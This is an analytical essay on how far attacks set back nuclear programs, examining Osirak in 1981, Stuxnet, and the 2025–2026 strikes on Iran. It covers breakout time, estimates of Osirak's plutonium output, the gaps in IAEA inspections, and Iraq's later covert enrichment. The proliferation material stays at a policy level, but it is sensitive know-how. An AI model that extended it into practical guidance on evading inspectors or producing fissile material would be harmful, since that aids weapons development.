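# How nuclear programs recovered after Osirak, Stuxnet and the 2025 strikes on Iran

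## What does it mean to set a nuclear program back?

The attack on Osirak, Stuxnet and the 2025 strikes on Iran were all attempts to slow a nuclear program by attacking its equipment. In 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a research reactor that France had sold to Iraq. Around 2009 and 2010 the Stuxnet malware broke uranium centrifuges at Natanz, an enrichment plant in central Iran. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Natanz and other Iranian nuclear sites, and on 28 February 2026 they began a second war with Iran. Governments and scholars often cite these cases when they argue over whether force can keep a state from getting the bomb. Writers on AI policy have since used them to ask what a state would do after losing the data centers behind its AI program.

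Both debates tend to focus on a single number, the months or years by which an attack "set the program back". That number means little unless we know what the program was working toward and when it would have got there without the attack.

### Two routes to a bomb

A nuclear bomb needs fissile material, either highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Getting this material is most of the work. Bunn (2021), a Harvard specialist in nuclear policy, estimates that producing it took more than 90 percent of the effort in the Manhattan Project, the American program that built the first bombs. Bunn adds that most states could make at least a crude bomb if they had enough of it. Reactors and enrichment plants are therefore the natural targets for anyone trying to slow a program.

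Oelrich and Barzashka's *Centrifuges and Nuclear Weapon Proliferation* points out that plutonium does not occur in nature, so a state must make it in a reactor. While the reactor runs, some of the uranium in its fuel turns into plutonium. The spent fuel is highly radioactive, so operators have to separate the plutonium from it in a heavily shielded reprocessing plant. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *A Plutonium Primer* (2004), a self-sufficient producer also needs a mine, a mill, a purification plant, a fuel factory and a supply of heavy water or pure graphite. India, Iraq, Israel and Pakistan all sought foreign help with this route, while North Korea apparently built its reprocessing plant alone.

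A reactor is a tempting target because it is one large, conspicuous building, and a foreign supplier may refuse to sell another. But a state cannot get bomb material from a reactor without a steady supply of fuel and a reprocessing plant, so destroying the reactor delays a bomb only if the state had both or could have got them. Analysts still dispute how much plutonium Osirak could have made.

The uranium route relies instead on enrichment, which raises the share of the isotope uranium-235 from about 0.7 percent in natural uranium to less than 5 percent for most power reactors and about 90 percent for weapons. A centrifuge spins uranium gas at high speed to separate the uranium-235 from the slightly heavier uranium-238. One centrifuge does very little enrichment, so operators connect many of them into a cascade, in which each stage passes slightly richer gas to the next. Iran's first-generation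 centrifuge, the IR-1, is the type that Stuxnet damaged. By May 2025 Iran was running more than a hundred cascades of roughly 160 to 180 centrifuges each. Because an enrichment plant consists of thousands of small, similar machines, a state that loses its plant can start again with a few cascades in another building.

Most of the work in enrichment also comes early. Of every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, 7 are uranium-235. An ideal plant must remove 965 of the other atoms to reach 20 percent uranium-235, then only about 27 more to reach 90 percent. The Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran’s Nuclear Program* (2020) puts the effort needed to reach 20 percent at about nine tenths of that needed to reach 90. Bombing that destroys every centrifuge but leaves the stockpile of partly enriched uranium intact therefore leaves most of the work done.

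Weaponization, the step after making the material, is the work of turning it into a bomb that functions and that a missile or aircraft can deliver. It takes fewer resources than making the material and is easier to hide, but it is still a real hurdle. According to the Congressional Research Service briefing *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026), the US government assesses that Iran halted its weapons program in late 2003, and inspectors' reports indicate that it does not yet have a viable weapon design.

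### What inspectors can and cannot see

Most of what the public knows about these programs comes from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). States that join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) without nuclear weapons accept IAEA safeguards, which are inspections and accounting to check that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. The IAEA describes bookkeeping as the core of this work. Inspectors compare a plant's records with the state's declarations, verify the stocks, take environmental samples, and leave seals and cameras to cover the time between visits. Under the basic agreement, routine inspections reach only certain points at declared locations. A supplementary agreement, the Additional Protocol, gives inspectors access to more places at short notice, so the agency can also offer some assurance that a state has no undeclared sites.

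Inspectors may miss a secret plant in a country without the Additional Protocol. They may also miss much of weaponization, because safeguards focus exclusively on nuclear material, as Bunn notes, and a good part of the work on a bomb can be done without any.

Iran restricted inspectors in stages, beginning well before the bombing. It stopped applying the Additional Protocol in February 2021, and inspectors have had no access to its centrifuge workshops since then. In June 2022 it had the IAEA's extra cameras taken down. The IAEA (2025) concluded that it had lost track of how many centrifuges Iran had made and could not restore that knowledge. IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026), a report from June 2026, estimates that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60 percent on 13 June 2025, the day the bombing began. The agency could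 not say how large the stock was a year later, or where it was.

An attack that ends inspections also removes the best public evidence of what it achieved. Inspectors visited Iran's Bushehr power plant in the first days of June 2026, but Iran let them into no nuclear facility in the next reporting period, according to a joint Western statement in the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026). Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reported that by 13 November inspectors had still not returned to any of the sites bombed in June 2025, and that the IAEA did not know the exact location of an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran had declared to it the day before the war.

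### Three clocks

Estimates of how long a nuclear program needs to recover may refer to any of three durations. Rebuilding time is how long the state would take to restore the destroyed plant to its former capacity. Breakout time is how long it would take to make enough weapon-grade material for one bomb. Analysts often assume this amount is 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, the IAEA's benchmark. The time to a usable weapon also includes weaponization.

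Breakout time can change a lot while the time to a weapon hardly changes. Iran's estimated breakout time was two to three months before an interim deal in 2013. The 2015 nuclear agreement, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, lengthened it to about twelve months. By May 2025, after the United States had left the agreement and Iran had gone far past its limits, the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency judged it to be "probably less than one week". When negotiators concluded the 2015 agreement, the US intelligence community estimated that weaponization would take about a year, and a State Department official gave the same estimate in April 2022. General Mark Milley, then the top US military officer, said "several months" in 2023 but didn't explain his assumptions. The 2015 estimate also assumed that Iran could make the material and work on the weapon at the same time, so the total time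 would depend on the slower task.

Suppose bombing lengthens breakout from a week to six months while weaponization still takes a year. If the two run in parallel, the first weapon is ready on the same day as before. That assumption is somewhat generous to the bomb-maker, since the last steps of weaponization need the material in hand, but it shows why adding months to breakout does not necessarily delay a weapon by as many months. An attack on laboratories and scientists, by contrast, could delay the weapon without changing breakout time.

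Breakout time has other weaknesses. It usually assumes that Iran would use its declared plants, but the US government long thought secret ones more likely, according to the Congressional Research Service. It counts the material for only one untested bomb, which is of little use as a deterrent. It also measures capacity and doesn't show whether a government has decided to build a weapon, as the Arms Control Association pointed out in 2020, when Iran's breakout time was shrinking and US officials saw no sign of such a decision.

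The June 2025 strikes set off a public dispute, largely about how long they had delayed Iran's nuclear program. About two weeks after the American raid, Mark Cancian and Chris Park examined the dispute in *Disentangling the Five Key Questions on Iran's Nuclear Program*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute. They argued that commentators were answering one question and applying the answer to another. They separated five questions: whether the raid was a technical achievement, how much damage the whole air campaign did, how effective the American strikes in particular were, whether Iran kept enough capability to produce a weapon, and whether it could eventually rebuild its program.

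How far the 2025 strikes set Iran back depends on the measure. The American raid succeeded "without question" as a military operation, with seven bombers flying 36 hours and dropping fourteen 30,000-pound bombs with precision, but that doesn't measure delay. Measured by rebuilding time, the damage was significant, because most or all of the centrifuges had probably suffered, and restoring over a hundred cascades would take a great deal of time and money. Cancian and Park thought it was too early to do more than speculate about the American bombs' effect underground. The strikes seemed to do much less to delay a weapon, because Iran could build a single bomb without restoring its old enrichment industry. With roughly 400 kilograms of 60 percent enriched uranium unaccounted for, a few surviving or new cascades might be enough. Some outside experts thought a weapon was possible within a year,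 while Israel's atomic energy commission spoke of a delay of many years. In the long run, Iran still had the knowledge to rebuild, so the outcome depended on whether its leaders would choose to pay for it.

Even careful analysts easily confuse different measures of time, and they have described a leaked preliminary assessment by the Defense Intelligence Agency in terms of three different quantities. CSIS says at one point that the assessment found the program had lost only several months, and at another that it suggested Iran could have a weapon in nine months. In the Washington Institute's *Did the Attacks on Iran Succeed?*, Richard Nephew, a former US deputy special envoy for Iran, describes it as an estimate that the strikes had added a few months to breakout time.

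Nephew later argued in the Washington Institute's *Iran's Nuclear Reconstitution Options* that official estimates differed mainly because each used its own benchmark for "reconstitution". The word here means restoring a program's ability to reach its goal, whether by rebuilding what the attack destroyed or by taking another route. Iran could retreat to foreign-supplied reactors, rebuild everything under inspection, rebuild everything in secret, or drop the civilian program and keep a small, deeply buried one meant only for weapons. Nephew thought the last option much more likely than a full secret rebuild. If Iran chose it, Iran might never rebuild the old plant, and observers could learn almost nothing about the danger from how long rebuilding would take.

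### Setback as a comparison

A setback is the time between when a nuclear program would have reached its goal without an attack and when it reaches that goal after one. Its length depends only partly on how much equipment was destroyed, so heavy damage does not always mean a long setback.

Suppose a program is four years from its goal when an attack destroys three years' worth of work. At the old pace, it would now need seven years. But the attack alarms the government, which doubles its effort and finishes in three and a half years. Despite the damage, the program reaches its goal six months earlier than it would have without the attack.

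In general, if *W* years of work remain, an attack destroys *L* years' worth and the state then works at *m* times its old pace, the setback is (*W* + *L*)/*m* − *W* years. In the example, a 75 percent increase in pace is enough to cancel the setback. A program only one year from its goal that lost the same three years would have to work four times as fast to break even. Real programs cannot speed up so easily, because doubling the money rarely doubles the pace and some steps cannot be rushed. Attacks also differ in what they can destroy. According to an article from Harvard's Belfer Center, bombing a suspect research reactor is likely to cause a different delay from bombing a state that is mastering the whole fuel cycle.

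It is harder to estimate when the program would have reached its goal without the attack, because the government might already have been about to double its effort for other reasons, such as a war with a neighbor. The table compares the cases.

| Invented case | Time to goal without the attack | Time to goal after it | Setback |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pace never changes | 4 years | 7 years | 3 years |
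| The attack causes the effort to double | 4 years | 3.5 years | minus 6 months |
| The effort would have doubled anyway | 2 years | 3.5 years | 1.5 years |

In both of the last two cases, an outside observer sees an attack, a burst of activity, and success after three and a half years. Yet the attack backfired in one case and delayed success by eighteen months in the other. Inspections and satellite photographs cannot settle which happened, because the difference depends on when the program would have succeeded without the attack. Iraq and Iran are even harder to judge because neither is known to have built a bomb, so the dates of success with and without the attack are both hypothetical.

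Analysts can still narrow the range. In *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the “Success” at Osiraq*, the political scientist Dan Reiter asks how much plutonium the reactor could have produced, whether inspectors would have caught any diversion, and what course the Iraqi program took after the raid. The first two questions help estimate when Iraq could have had a bomb without the attack, and the third when it could have had one after the attack. If foreign suppliers or inspectors would have stopped the reactor from supplying plutonium for a weapon anyway, even destroying it completely delayed an Iraqi bomb very little. Estimates should also account for diplomacy. The 2015 agreement lengthened Iran's breakout time by most of a year without an attack, so an estimate of what bombing gained depends partly on what one thinks negotiators could have achieved instead.

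### The attacks in order

- **7 June 1981.** Eight Israeli F-16s destroy the larger of the two reactors at Osirak before it begins operating. The attack lasts less than two minutes.
- **Around 2009 and 2010.** Stuxnet damages IR-1 centrifuges at Natanz.
- **13 to 24 June 2025.** Israel attacks several Iranian nuclear facilities, and on 22 June the United States strikes three. The IAEA decides by the end of the month to withdraw its inspectors.
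- **28 February 2026.** Israel and the United States begin further attacks on Iran, which reach some nuclear sites again. In early March satellite images show damage to the entrance buildings of the main enrichment plant at Natanz.

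## How much did the 1981 raid on Osirak delay an Iraqi bomb?

Estimates of how long the raid on Osirak delayed an Iraqi bomb range from zero to fifteen years. Ehud Barak, a former Israeli prime minister, gave the fifteen-year figure in 2002. Reiter argues that the raid caused no substantial delay and may even have brought a bomb closer. The raid wrecked the reactor, but there is disagreement about what Iraq could have done with it if it had survived.

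### The reactor and the raid

Iraq already had a small Soviet research reactor when it began negotiating with France for a larger one around the end of 1974. It wanted a gas-graphite reactor, which according to Reiter would have made enough plutonium for five to eight warheads a year. France refused and instead sold Iraq a 70-megawatt research reactor and a much smaller one, which Iraq named Tammuz 1 and Tammuz 2. "Osirak" usually refers to the larger reactor. Scientists use reactors of this type to test how materials withstand radiation. The core sits in a pool of ordinary water and is visible from above.

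In September 1975 Saddam Hussein, then Iraq's vice president, publicly called the reactor purchase "the first actual step in the production of an Arab atomic weapon". The contract left him little room to use the reactor for that purpose. According to the Arms Control Association's *Osirak and Its Lessons for Iran Policy*, Iraq accepted regular IAEA inspections and French management of the reactor through 1989, and France could withhold fuel if it found signs of misuse. The fuel itself was a risk, because each load was 12 kilograms of uranium enriched to 93 percent, which could be used in a bomb without further enrichment. Italy also sold Iraq several laboratories, including "hot cells" (shielded rooms for handling radioactive material), where Iraq might have separated plutonium.

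Israel tried to persuade France to cancel the deal and then turned to sabotage. In April 1979 explosions hit the French warehouse where the reactor core was awaiting shipment, but the project went ahead. Iranian aircraft bombed the site in September 1980 but did little damage. Israeli F-16s carrying sixteen bombs attacked it on 7 June 1981.

*The Iraqi Nuclear Program*, a 1983 CIA review, found that the bombs had destroyed the reactor's containment vessel and control room, both above ground, but that many of the underground components had suffered little or no damage. The fuel also survived. In *Safeguards and Tamuz*, Hans Gruemm, the IAEA's head of safeguards, reported that inspectors who visited in November 1981 accounted for all of the French fuel, about 12.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. Nearly all of it was in the pool of the small reactor next door, which the bombs had missed.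 Israel had destroyed Iraq's best means of making plutonium but left Iraq with about half the highly enriched uranium that the IAEA counts as enough for a bomb.

Israel said it had to strike before the reactor started up because bombing it later would have spread lethal fallout over Baghdad. A Congressional Research Service analyst found no plausible risk of lethal exposure there, even with assumptions chosen to make the contamination worse, such as a bomb that vaporized the core and a wind blowing toward the city. The calculation was printed in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *The Israeli Air Strike* (1981). If the calculation is right, Israel could have waited to see whether Iraq misused the reactor, and bombed it only if it did.

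### The talks on a replacement

The CIA thought France would need one to three years to rebuild Osirak, or longer if Israel interfered again. If France had rebuilt it promptly, Iraq would have lost at most a few years of reactor operation.

France and Iraq did negotiate over a new reactor. Nonpro Archive's *Pages 28-29 from FCO 84179* (2023) summarizes a December 1981 British telegram from Baghdad, which described the talks as slow because the Iraqis seemed unsure where they wanted the reactor and what fuel it should use. The two governments had disagreed about fuel since before the raid. In the late 1970s France had developed a fuel called Caramel, enriched to only about 7 percent, too little for a bomb. It tried to switch Iraq to Caramel, but Iraq refused, and France kept to the original deal, largely because Caramel was not yet commercially available. In December 1981 the French government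 decided to insist on Caramel, and it soon announced that it would supply no other fuel for a rebuilt reactor.

Saudi Arabia agreed to help pay for the rebuilding, but by January 1984 France had shelved the plan, according to the *Financial Times*. In 1985 Iraq secretly began work on its own plutonium reactor, known as Project 182, but it never got beyond theoretical studies. French engineers could have rebuilt the original reactor in a few years, but the loss became permanent because France would not provide another and Iraq could not build one itself.

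It's less clear that the raid made France take a harder line. François Mitterrand had become president in May 1981, a few weeks before the attack, and he was friendlier to Israel than his predecessors and more committed to controlling nuclear exports. Reiter finds no solid evidence that the raid, rather than the change of president, explains France's decision on Caramel. If France would have switched fuels anyway, Iraq would have lost its supply of bomb-grade uranium even with Osirak intact.

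### How much plutonium could Osirak have made?

A reactor makes plutonium when uranium-238 absorbs neutrons. Osirak's highly enriched fuel contained very little uranium-238, so Iraq would have had to expose natural or depleted uranium to spare neutrons from the core. It could have placed this uranium in vacant positions in the core or, more ambitiously, surrounded the core with a "blanket" of it. Either way, relatively few neutrons would have been available, because the reactor was cooled with ordinary water.

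Reiter collects estimates of the reactor's yearly plutonium output that differ by a factor of 25. The CIA put it at about 1 kilogram, the Iraqis at 2, the French at 4 and the Israelis at 8. Jeremy Tamsett, who wrote what Reiter considers the best-argued defense of the raid, put it at 25. The most sophisticated bomb design needs about 5 kilograms of plutonium, but Iraq may not have been able to build it. The Congressional Research Service used a figure of 15 kilograms for a simpler design. Dividing these amounts by the yearly output gives the time Iraq would have needed to make the plutonium for one bomb.

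| Estimate | Output per year | Time to make 5 kg | Time to make 15 kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIA, uranium in vacant core positions | 1 kg | 5 years | 15 years |
| Iraq | 2 kg | 2.5 years | 7.5 years |
| France | 4 kg | 15 months | 3 years 9 months |
| Israel | 8 kg | 7.5 months | almost 2 years |
| CIA, blanket around the core | 10 kg | 6 months | 18 months |
| Tamsett | 25 kg | about 10 weeks | about 7 months |

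These times leave out everything else a bomb requires, including separating the plutonium from the irradiated uranium. They also depend on the reactor working. Mahdi Obeidi, one of Iraq's nuclear scientists, later wrote that faulty aluminum pipes would have needed about $25 million in repairs.

Much of the spread comes from different assumptions about how Iraq would have run the reactor. The table has two rows for the CIA because its analysts considered two ways of running it, and the usual figure of 1 kilogram applies only to the more modest one. The best-known figure from the Congressional Research Service, that Iraq would have needed 10 to 30 years to make enough plutonium for one bomb, also assumes modest use. It comes from a paper for the Senate Foreign Relations Committee and applies to a reactor doing ordinary research and yielding at most a kilogram a year. For a reactor run purely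 for plutonium, the paper gives 6 to 10 kilograms a year as more likely, and in theory one sophisticated bomb within two years. It describes the necessary assumptions as unlikely to hold because Iraq would have had to fool the inspectors and have a bomb design ready, though the reactor itself could have made the material.

Other official estimates for all-out production are similar. The State Department's "high case" was 5 to 10 kilograms a year, and Gruemm put the reactor's maximum output at one or two "significant quantities" of 8 kilograms each. JTA's *Cranston Presents IAEA Documents Showing Iraq Could Have Produced Up to Three* reported that U.S. Senator Alan Cranston cited internal IAEA documents that put the output at up to three bombs' worth a year. Tamsett's figure, which is close to that, looks too high, but even a third of it would have been enough for a bomb within a year or two.

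All-out production would also have used a lot of French fuel. The CIA thought a blanket would require about six core loads a year instead of the usual three or four. According to figures that the Congressional Research Service gave the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, operators would replace fuel once about 30 percent of its uranium-235 had fissioned, and every kilogram that fissioned could yield about half a kilogram of plutonium in the surrounding uranium. By a rough calculation, a 12-kilogram load would then give about 1.7 kilograms of plutonium and six loads about 10 kilograms, which matches the CIA's figure for a blanket. A bomb with 5 kilograms of plutonium would have taken about three loads, and France had delivered one.

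The fast times in the table therefore depend on France shipping fuel at an abnormal rate until the work was done. Iraq might have made plutonium secretly at a slower pace, but it's hard to see how it could have made it quickly without being noticed.

### Would anyone have noticed?

Roger Richter, the only American inspector in the IAEA section that covered Iraq, resigned nine days after the raid. On 19 June 1981 he told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that safeguards would have failed. Inspectors checked only the material that Iraq declared. Iraq had bought about 100 tons of uranium concentrate, which did not come under full safeguards until it was processed, and the Italian laboratories were outside safeguards as well. Iraq could turn the concentrate into uranium targets, irradiate them in Osirak and extract the plutonium in the hot cells. Inspectors came only three times a year and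 gave weeks of notice, while Iraq could clear the reactor of illicit targets within days. Iraq could also reject inspectors by nationality, and since 1976 only Soviet and Hungarian nationals had inspected its facilities. Richter thought that even cameras would be of limited help, because researchers constantly move samples in and out of such a reactor.

Gruemm replied that this former inspector had never been in Iraq, and that the IAEA scheduled three visits a year because the reactor had not started up and the stock of fuel was too small for a bomb. The IAEA planned to visit every two weeks once more fuel arrived, and later to install tamper-proof cameras. The hot cells would have come under safeguards as soon as nuclear material entered them. Umberto Colombo, the chairman of Italy's nuclear energy commission, denied in Time's *Could Iraq Have Cheated* that Iraq could use the Italian facilities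 to make plutonium for bombs.

In comments that the IAEA confirmed as accurate, American officials agreed with Richter that the existing checks could not have caught secret plutonium production in a running reactor. They disagreed with his assumption that the checks would have stayed the same. But at the time of the raid, Iraq and the IAEA were still negotiating the detailed inspection rules for Osirak. Gruemm wrote that Iraq had indicated it would accept any arrangement that did not single it out. The argument that inspections would have worked depends on Iraq following through.

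Iraq's wartime record gives some reason for doubt. After the Iranian air raid in 1980, Iraq kept inspectors out for a few months, saying the site was unsafe. When they returned in January 1981, they worked at night under a blackout, and a blackout could also have kept cameras from recording usable images. But some French technicians stayed on site while the inspectors were away, and the IAEA later accounted for all the fuel.

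Iraq would have found it harder to hide a uranium blanket from people who worked at the reactor than from the IAEA's bookkeeping. Herbert Kouts, who headed the nuclear energy department at Brookhaven National Laboratory, conceded to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that the bookkeeping would probably not have exposed a secret effort, but he expected the physical signs to reveal it. The extra uranium would generate perhaps 10 percent as much heat as the core, so Iraq would need a cooling system that visitors would probably notice, and it would have to move the irradiated uranium in heavy shielded containers. Reiter adds that making enough plutonium for one weapon would have required moving highly radioactive rods in and out of the pool some 1,200 times. French technicians were at the reactor continuously and filed daily reports. If they had become suspicious, France could have ended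 the effort by sending no more fuel.

The slow method is harder to rule out. The CIA's confidence that the French or the IAEA would detect cheating applied only to a blanket. Uranium in vacant core positions would have been less conspicuous, and Richter's worries about infrequent visits and ambiguous camera footage are more serious for this method. But it yields only about a kilogram of plutonium a year, so Iraq would have had to avoid detection for five years to make the smallest bomb, or for fifteen to make a simple one.

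Iraq might also have left the NPT and made plutonium openly. The Israeli physicist Yuval Ne'eman said that safeguards worked as long as a country respected them, but that any country could leave the treaty on three months' notice. Gruemm took the point seriously and wrote that early detection deters a state only if it expects to be punished. France's control of the fuel would have limited what Iraq could do, because Iraq could not have kept the reactor running for long after expelling the French. But Iraq would have kept any plutonium it had already made and any unused fuel.

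That fuel may have been the greater danger. According to the paper for the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, Iraq could in theory have made one bomb from two fresh loads of highly enriched uranium, within a few weeks to a few months if it had everything else ready. The author thought it implausible that Iraq could divert that much, and the French government said it would make fresh fuel radioactive and so harder to handle. Caramel fuel would have removed this danger but would not have ruled out making plutonium, although Reiter is right that it was less suited to that. The CIA expected a rebuilt reactor to run on lower-enriched fuel and still thought it could make 1 kilogram of plutonium a year, or up to 10 with a blanket.

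### What Iraq wanted the reactor for

The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, who interviewed Iraqi scientists after the American invasion of 2003, doubts that Iraq meant to make bomb material at Osirak. She writes in the Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* that Iraq wanted the reactor to build know-how, which it would need if it later acquired an uninspected reactor that was better at making plutonium. She also writes that the Iraqi program was in a state of "drift" before the raid, without consistent political direction or basic organization.

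The CIA took a similar view in 1983, when it judged that the program had still been at a "rudimentary" stage a few months before the raid, and it knew of no Iraqi group working on weapon design even then. According to The Independent's *Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq nuclear reactor may have fuelled Saddam's nuclear* (2021), declassified American documents strongly suggest that the European builders had already contained Iraq's nuclear ambitions.

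Other evidence suggests that Saddam wanted a bomb. Between 1978 and 1981 he repeatedly told aides that Iraq needed nuclear weapons to confront Israel. Khidhir Hamza, an Iraqi nuclear physicist who later defected, wrote that in December 1979 Saddam ordered his scientists to build a weapon in defiance of the NPT. Several people who knew the program have accused Hamza of exaggerating, so his account needs corroboration. But the two bodies of evidence do not really conflict, because Saddam could have wanted a bomb while his scientists regarded Osirak as a place to learn.

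If Osirak was mainly for training, the raid interrupted Iraq's preparation for a better reactor but did not destroy a source of bombs. This may be why Braut-Hegghammer (2011), in *Revisiting Osirak*, describes the effects as "mixed". She concludes that the raid triggered a secret weapons program where none had existed, but also pushed Iraq onto a harder and slower technical route. The second conclusion supports the raid's defenders, and Reiter does not offer them a similar point.

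### The case for a long delay

Barak's estimate of a fifteen-year delay is difficult to justify. After the raid Iraq turned to enriching uranium, and in 1990 the program's leader, Jafar Dhia Jafar, expected to have enough material for one bomb by 1993 or 1994. A fifteen-year delay would mean that, without the raid, Iraq would have had the material by 1978 or 1979, before France had delivered any fuel. The estimate makes sense only if it includes the years after 1991, when war damage, sanctions and inspectors were holding Iraq back.

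Kenneth Pollack, who had worked on Iraq at the US National Security Council, makes a more plausible argument that depends on a much shorter delay. He thinks the raid only set the program back, but by enough that Iraq had no bomb when the Gulf War began in 1991, and that inspections and sanctions kept it from building one afterward. Peter Ford argues similarly, in a thesis excerpted in History News Network's *Israel's Attack on Osiraq*, that the raid delayed the program but did not change Saddam's mind.

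Pollack could be right even though Osirak would have produced little plutonium. If the reactor had started in 1982 and run for about nine years, until the 1991 Gulf War, it would have made 9 kilograms even at the CIA's estimate of 1 kilogram a year. That is enough, in theory, for one sophisticated bomb. At the Iraqi estimate of 2 kilograms a year, it would have made 18, enough for a simple one. Anyone who argues that the raid caused little delay therefore has to show that somebody would have stopped the reactor, or that Iraq could not have turned the plutonium into a weapon.

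Tamsett treats Iraq's failure to build a bomb by 1991 as evidence that the raid worked. He argues that losing Osirak forced Iraq to switch from plutonium to uranium enrichment, where it could not overcome supply, scientific and engineering problems. Without the raid, he says, Iraq might have spent the same resources on secret plutonium reactors.

Reiter answers that France would have cut off fuel supplies once Iraq misused them, so Iraq would have had no more bomb material in the 1980s with Osirak than without it. He also doubts Iraq could have finished a secret reactor in time. Iraq probably began Project 182 only because it had lost Osirak, and planned to use pumps, heat exchangers and generators salvaged from the damaged reactor. I find this more persuasive than Tamsett's inference from 1991, since Iraq's failure on one route does not show it would have succeeded on the other.

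### Would plutonium have been enough?

Reiter makes another argument, which holds even if the French had noticed nothing. In 1991 Iraqi scientists still had to develop explosive lenses to compress the core evenly, a neutron initiator to start the chain reaction, and a weapon small enough for an aircraft or missile to carry. They would have needed all of these for either a plutonium or a uranium bomb, so Reiter concludes that Iraq would probably not have had a working bomb until some years after the Gulf War, with or without the raid.

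This assumes that the designers would have worked no faster if they had had plutonium, which may not be true. Robert Selden, a weapons physicist at Los Alamos, told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that fissile material was probably the main constraint on a small weapons program and that a state could do much of the design work before it had any. Iraq might have put more effort into design if Osirak had been producing plutonium. Some of the problems on Reiter's full list, such as missile guidance and finding a test site, also matter more for an arsenal than for a first crude device.

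Still, Reiter is probably right that Iraq would not have had a bomb by 1991 even without the raid. A plutonium bomb has to work by implosion, so Iraq would have needed to master explosive lenses. It failed to do so in a decade when, by his figures, it had about fifteen times the staff and money it had before the raid. Without the raid, a smaller program would have had to solve the same problem. The argument is less convincing for the mid-1990s, when Iraq might have had both a design and a store of plutonium.

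### The premises that matter

The answer depends mainly on how strictly France would have controlled the reactor and its fuel. If French technicians had stayed until 1989 and France had rationed the fuel, Osirak would not have supplied a bomb, so destroying it did not delay one by that route. If France had shipped six loads of fuel a year and ignored what Iraq did with them, Iraq might have had enough plutonium for a bomb by about 1984. Compared with Jafar's forecast of 1993 or 1994, the raid would then have delayed the bomb material by about ten years and a usable weapon by less. France's refusal to sell a gas-graphite reactor, its push for Caramel and its behavior after the raid all make the first case more likely. That case is less certain after 1989, because France had agreed to keep technicians at the site only until then.

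Lewis (2005), an arms control specialist, approaches the question of delay by judging whether a plutonium reactor under safeguards was riskier than a secret enrichment program. He would rather have faced the reactor. That comparison counts against the raid only if Iraq would not have started enriching uranium in secret without the raid.

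## Did the raid push Iraq into a larger secret program?

Within months of losing Osirak, Iraq decided to enrich uranium, and by 1991 its secret program employed thousands of people. Jafar, who ran most of it, told inspectors after the Gulf War that the program could not have gone ahead without the Israeli attack. But Saddam had spoken publicly of an Arab bomb in 1975, and Iraq was already at war with Iran when Israel attacked. Iraq also did not order its first enrichment factory until 1987.

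### Rebuilding in secret

Jafar was in prison at the time of the raid, held since 1979 on suspicion of working with the opposition. Reiter, drawing on the memoirs of Iraqi scientists, writes that Saddam brought him back in September 1981, asked why Israel could have nuclear weapons and Iraq could not, and told him to build one in secret.

Iraq could have left the NPT at this point, but Jafar argued that its enemies would take a withdrawal as proof of its intentions. "Better we stay inside and learn how to deceive them," he told Saddam. Iraq stayed in, and the IAEA confirmed that the reactor was a ruin, which made the country's nuclear ambitions appear to be over too. Inspectors went on checking reactor fuel at Tuwaitha, the research center near Baghdad where Osirak had stood. From 1987 Iraq ran experimental enrichment machines in another building there.

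David Albright, a physicist who took part in the inspections after the Gulf War, reconstructs the program in *Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium for Nuclear Weapons* (1997) from seized documents and interviews with the people who worked on it. Iraq pursued plutonium and enriched uranium at the same time. It soon found that nobody would sell it another reactor like Osirak. It also asked companies from five countries about putting a reactor underground, but this was too expensive, and one foreign firm warned that intelligence agencies would probably find it anyway.

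That left Project 182, a reactor Iraq planned to build itself, which Iraqi officials dated to 1984 or 1985, according to the IAEA's *The Implementation of United Nations Security Council Resolutions Relating to Iraq* (1996). The design followed a Canadian research reactor and could have made 8 to 10 kilograms of plutonium a year, about as much as Israel had expected from Osirak, without French technicians there to observe. But it needed 30 to 40 tonnes of heavy water, and Iraq had done little more than read about how to make it. Iraq let the project lapse in mid-1988 because enrichment had a higher priority. Iraq did secretly separate about 5 grams of plutonium from fuel irradiated in its old Soviet reactor, roughly a thousandth of what a sophisticated bomb needs.

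In the second half of 1981, Iraqi evaluators favored electromagnetic separation for enriching uranium. The United States had used this method to make the uranium for the Hiroshima bomb. A separator turns uranium into a beam of charged atoms and bends the beam with a large magnet. Uranium-235 follows a slightly tighter curve than the heavier uranium-238, so the two can be collected in different places. The method is expensive and needs a lot of labor, but it suited a country that had to work unnoticed because the United States had declassified much of the technology and export controls did not cover the main equipment. The machines also had no fast-moving parts, unlike centrifuges, which the evaluators thought were too difficult. In late 1981 Iraq set up an office under Jafar to plan plants that could each make 15 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium a year, roughly enough for one bomb.

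Jafar's team did not separate any uranium until January 1986. Whatever the raid did to Saddam's motives, it seems to have affected how Iraq built its plants. In April 1987 Iraq hired a Yugoslav firm to build a plant for 90 separators at Tarmiya, north of Baghdad, and it buried the power lines to hide the plant's electricity use. It then began a copy at Ash Sharqat, about 200 kilometers northwest of the capital, using only Iraqi builders. Albright thinks Iraq wanted two plants so that one might survive if an enemy found and destroyed the other. According to Reiter, the Soviet KGB also taught Iraq to disperse and disguise its facilities and to fit walls that blow away in a blast, so that workers can rebuild quickly around the surviving frame.

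A separate group under Obeidi worked on gaseous diffusion, which enriches uranium gas by pushing it through porous barriers, but made little progress. In August 1987 the group moved to Rashdiya, on the northern edge of Baghdad, under Saddam's son-in-law Hussein Kamel, and soon concentrated on centrifuges. Braut-Hegghammer writes in *Why some dictators are more likely to get nuclear weapons* that Kamel broke Saddam's "cardinal rule" for the program by seeking sensitive help abroad. This help made centrifuges possible. Between 1988 and 1990 German experts gave Iraq designs, components and classified technical reports. By August 1990 Iraq had one working centrifuge, the equipment to make more and a plan for 1,000.

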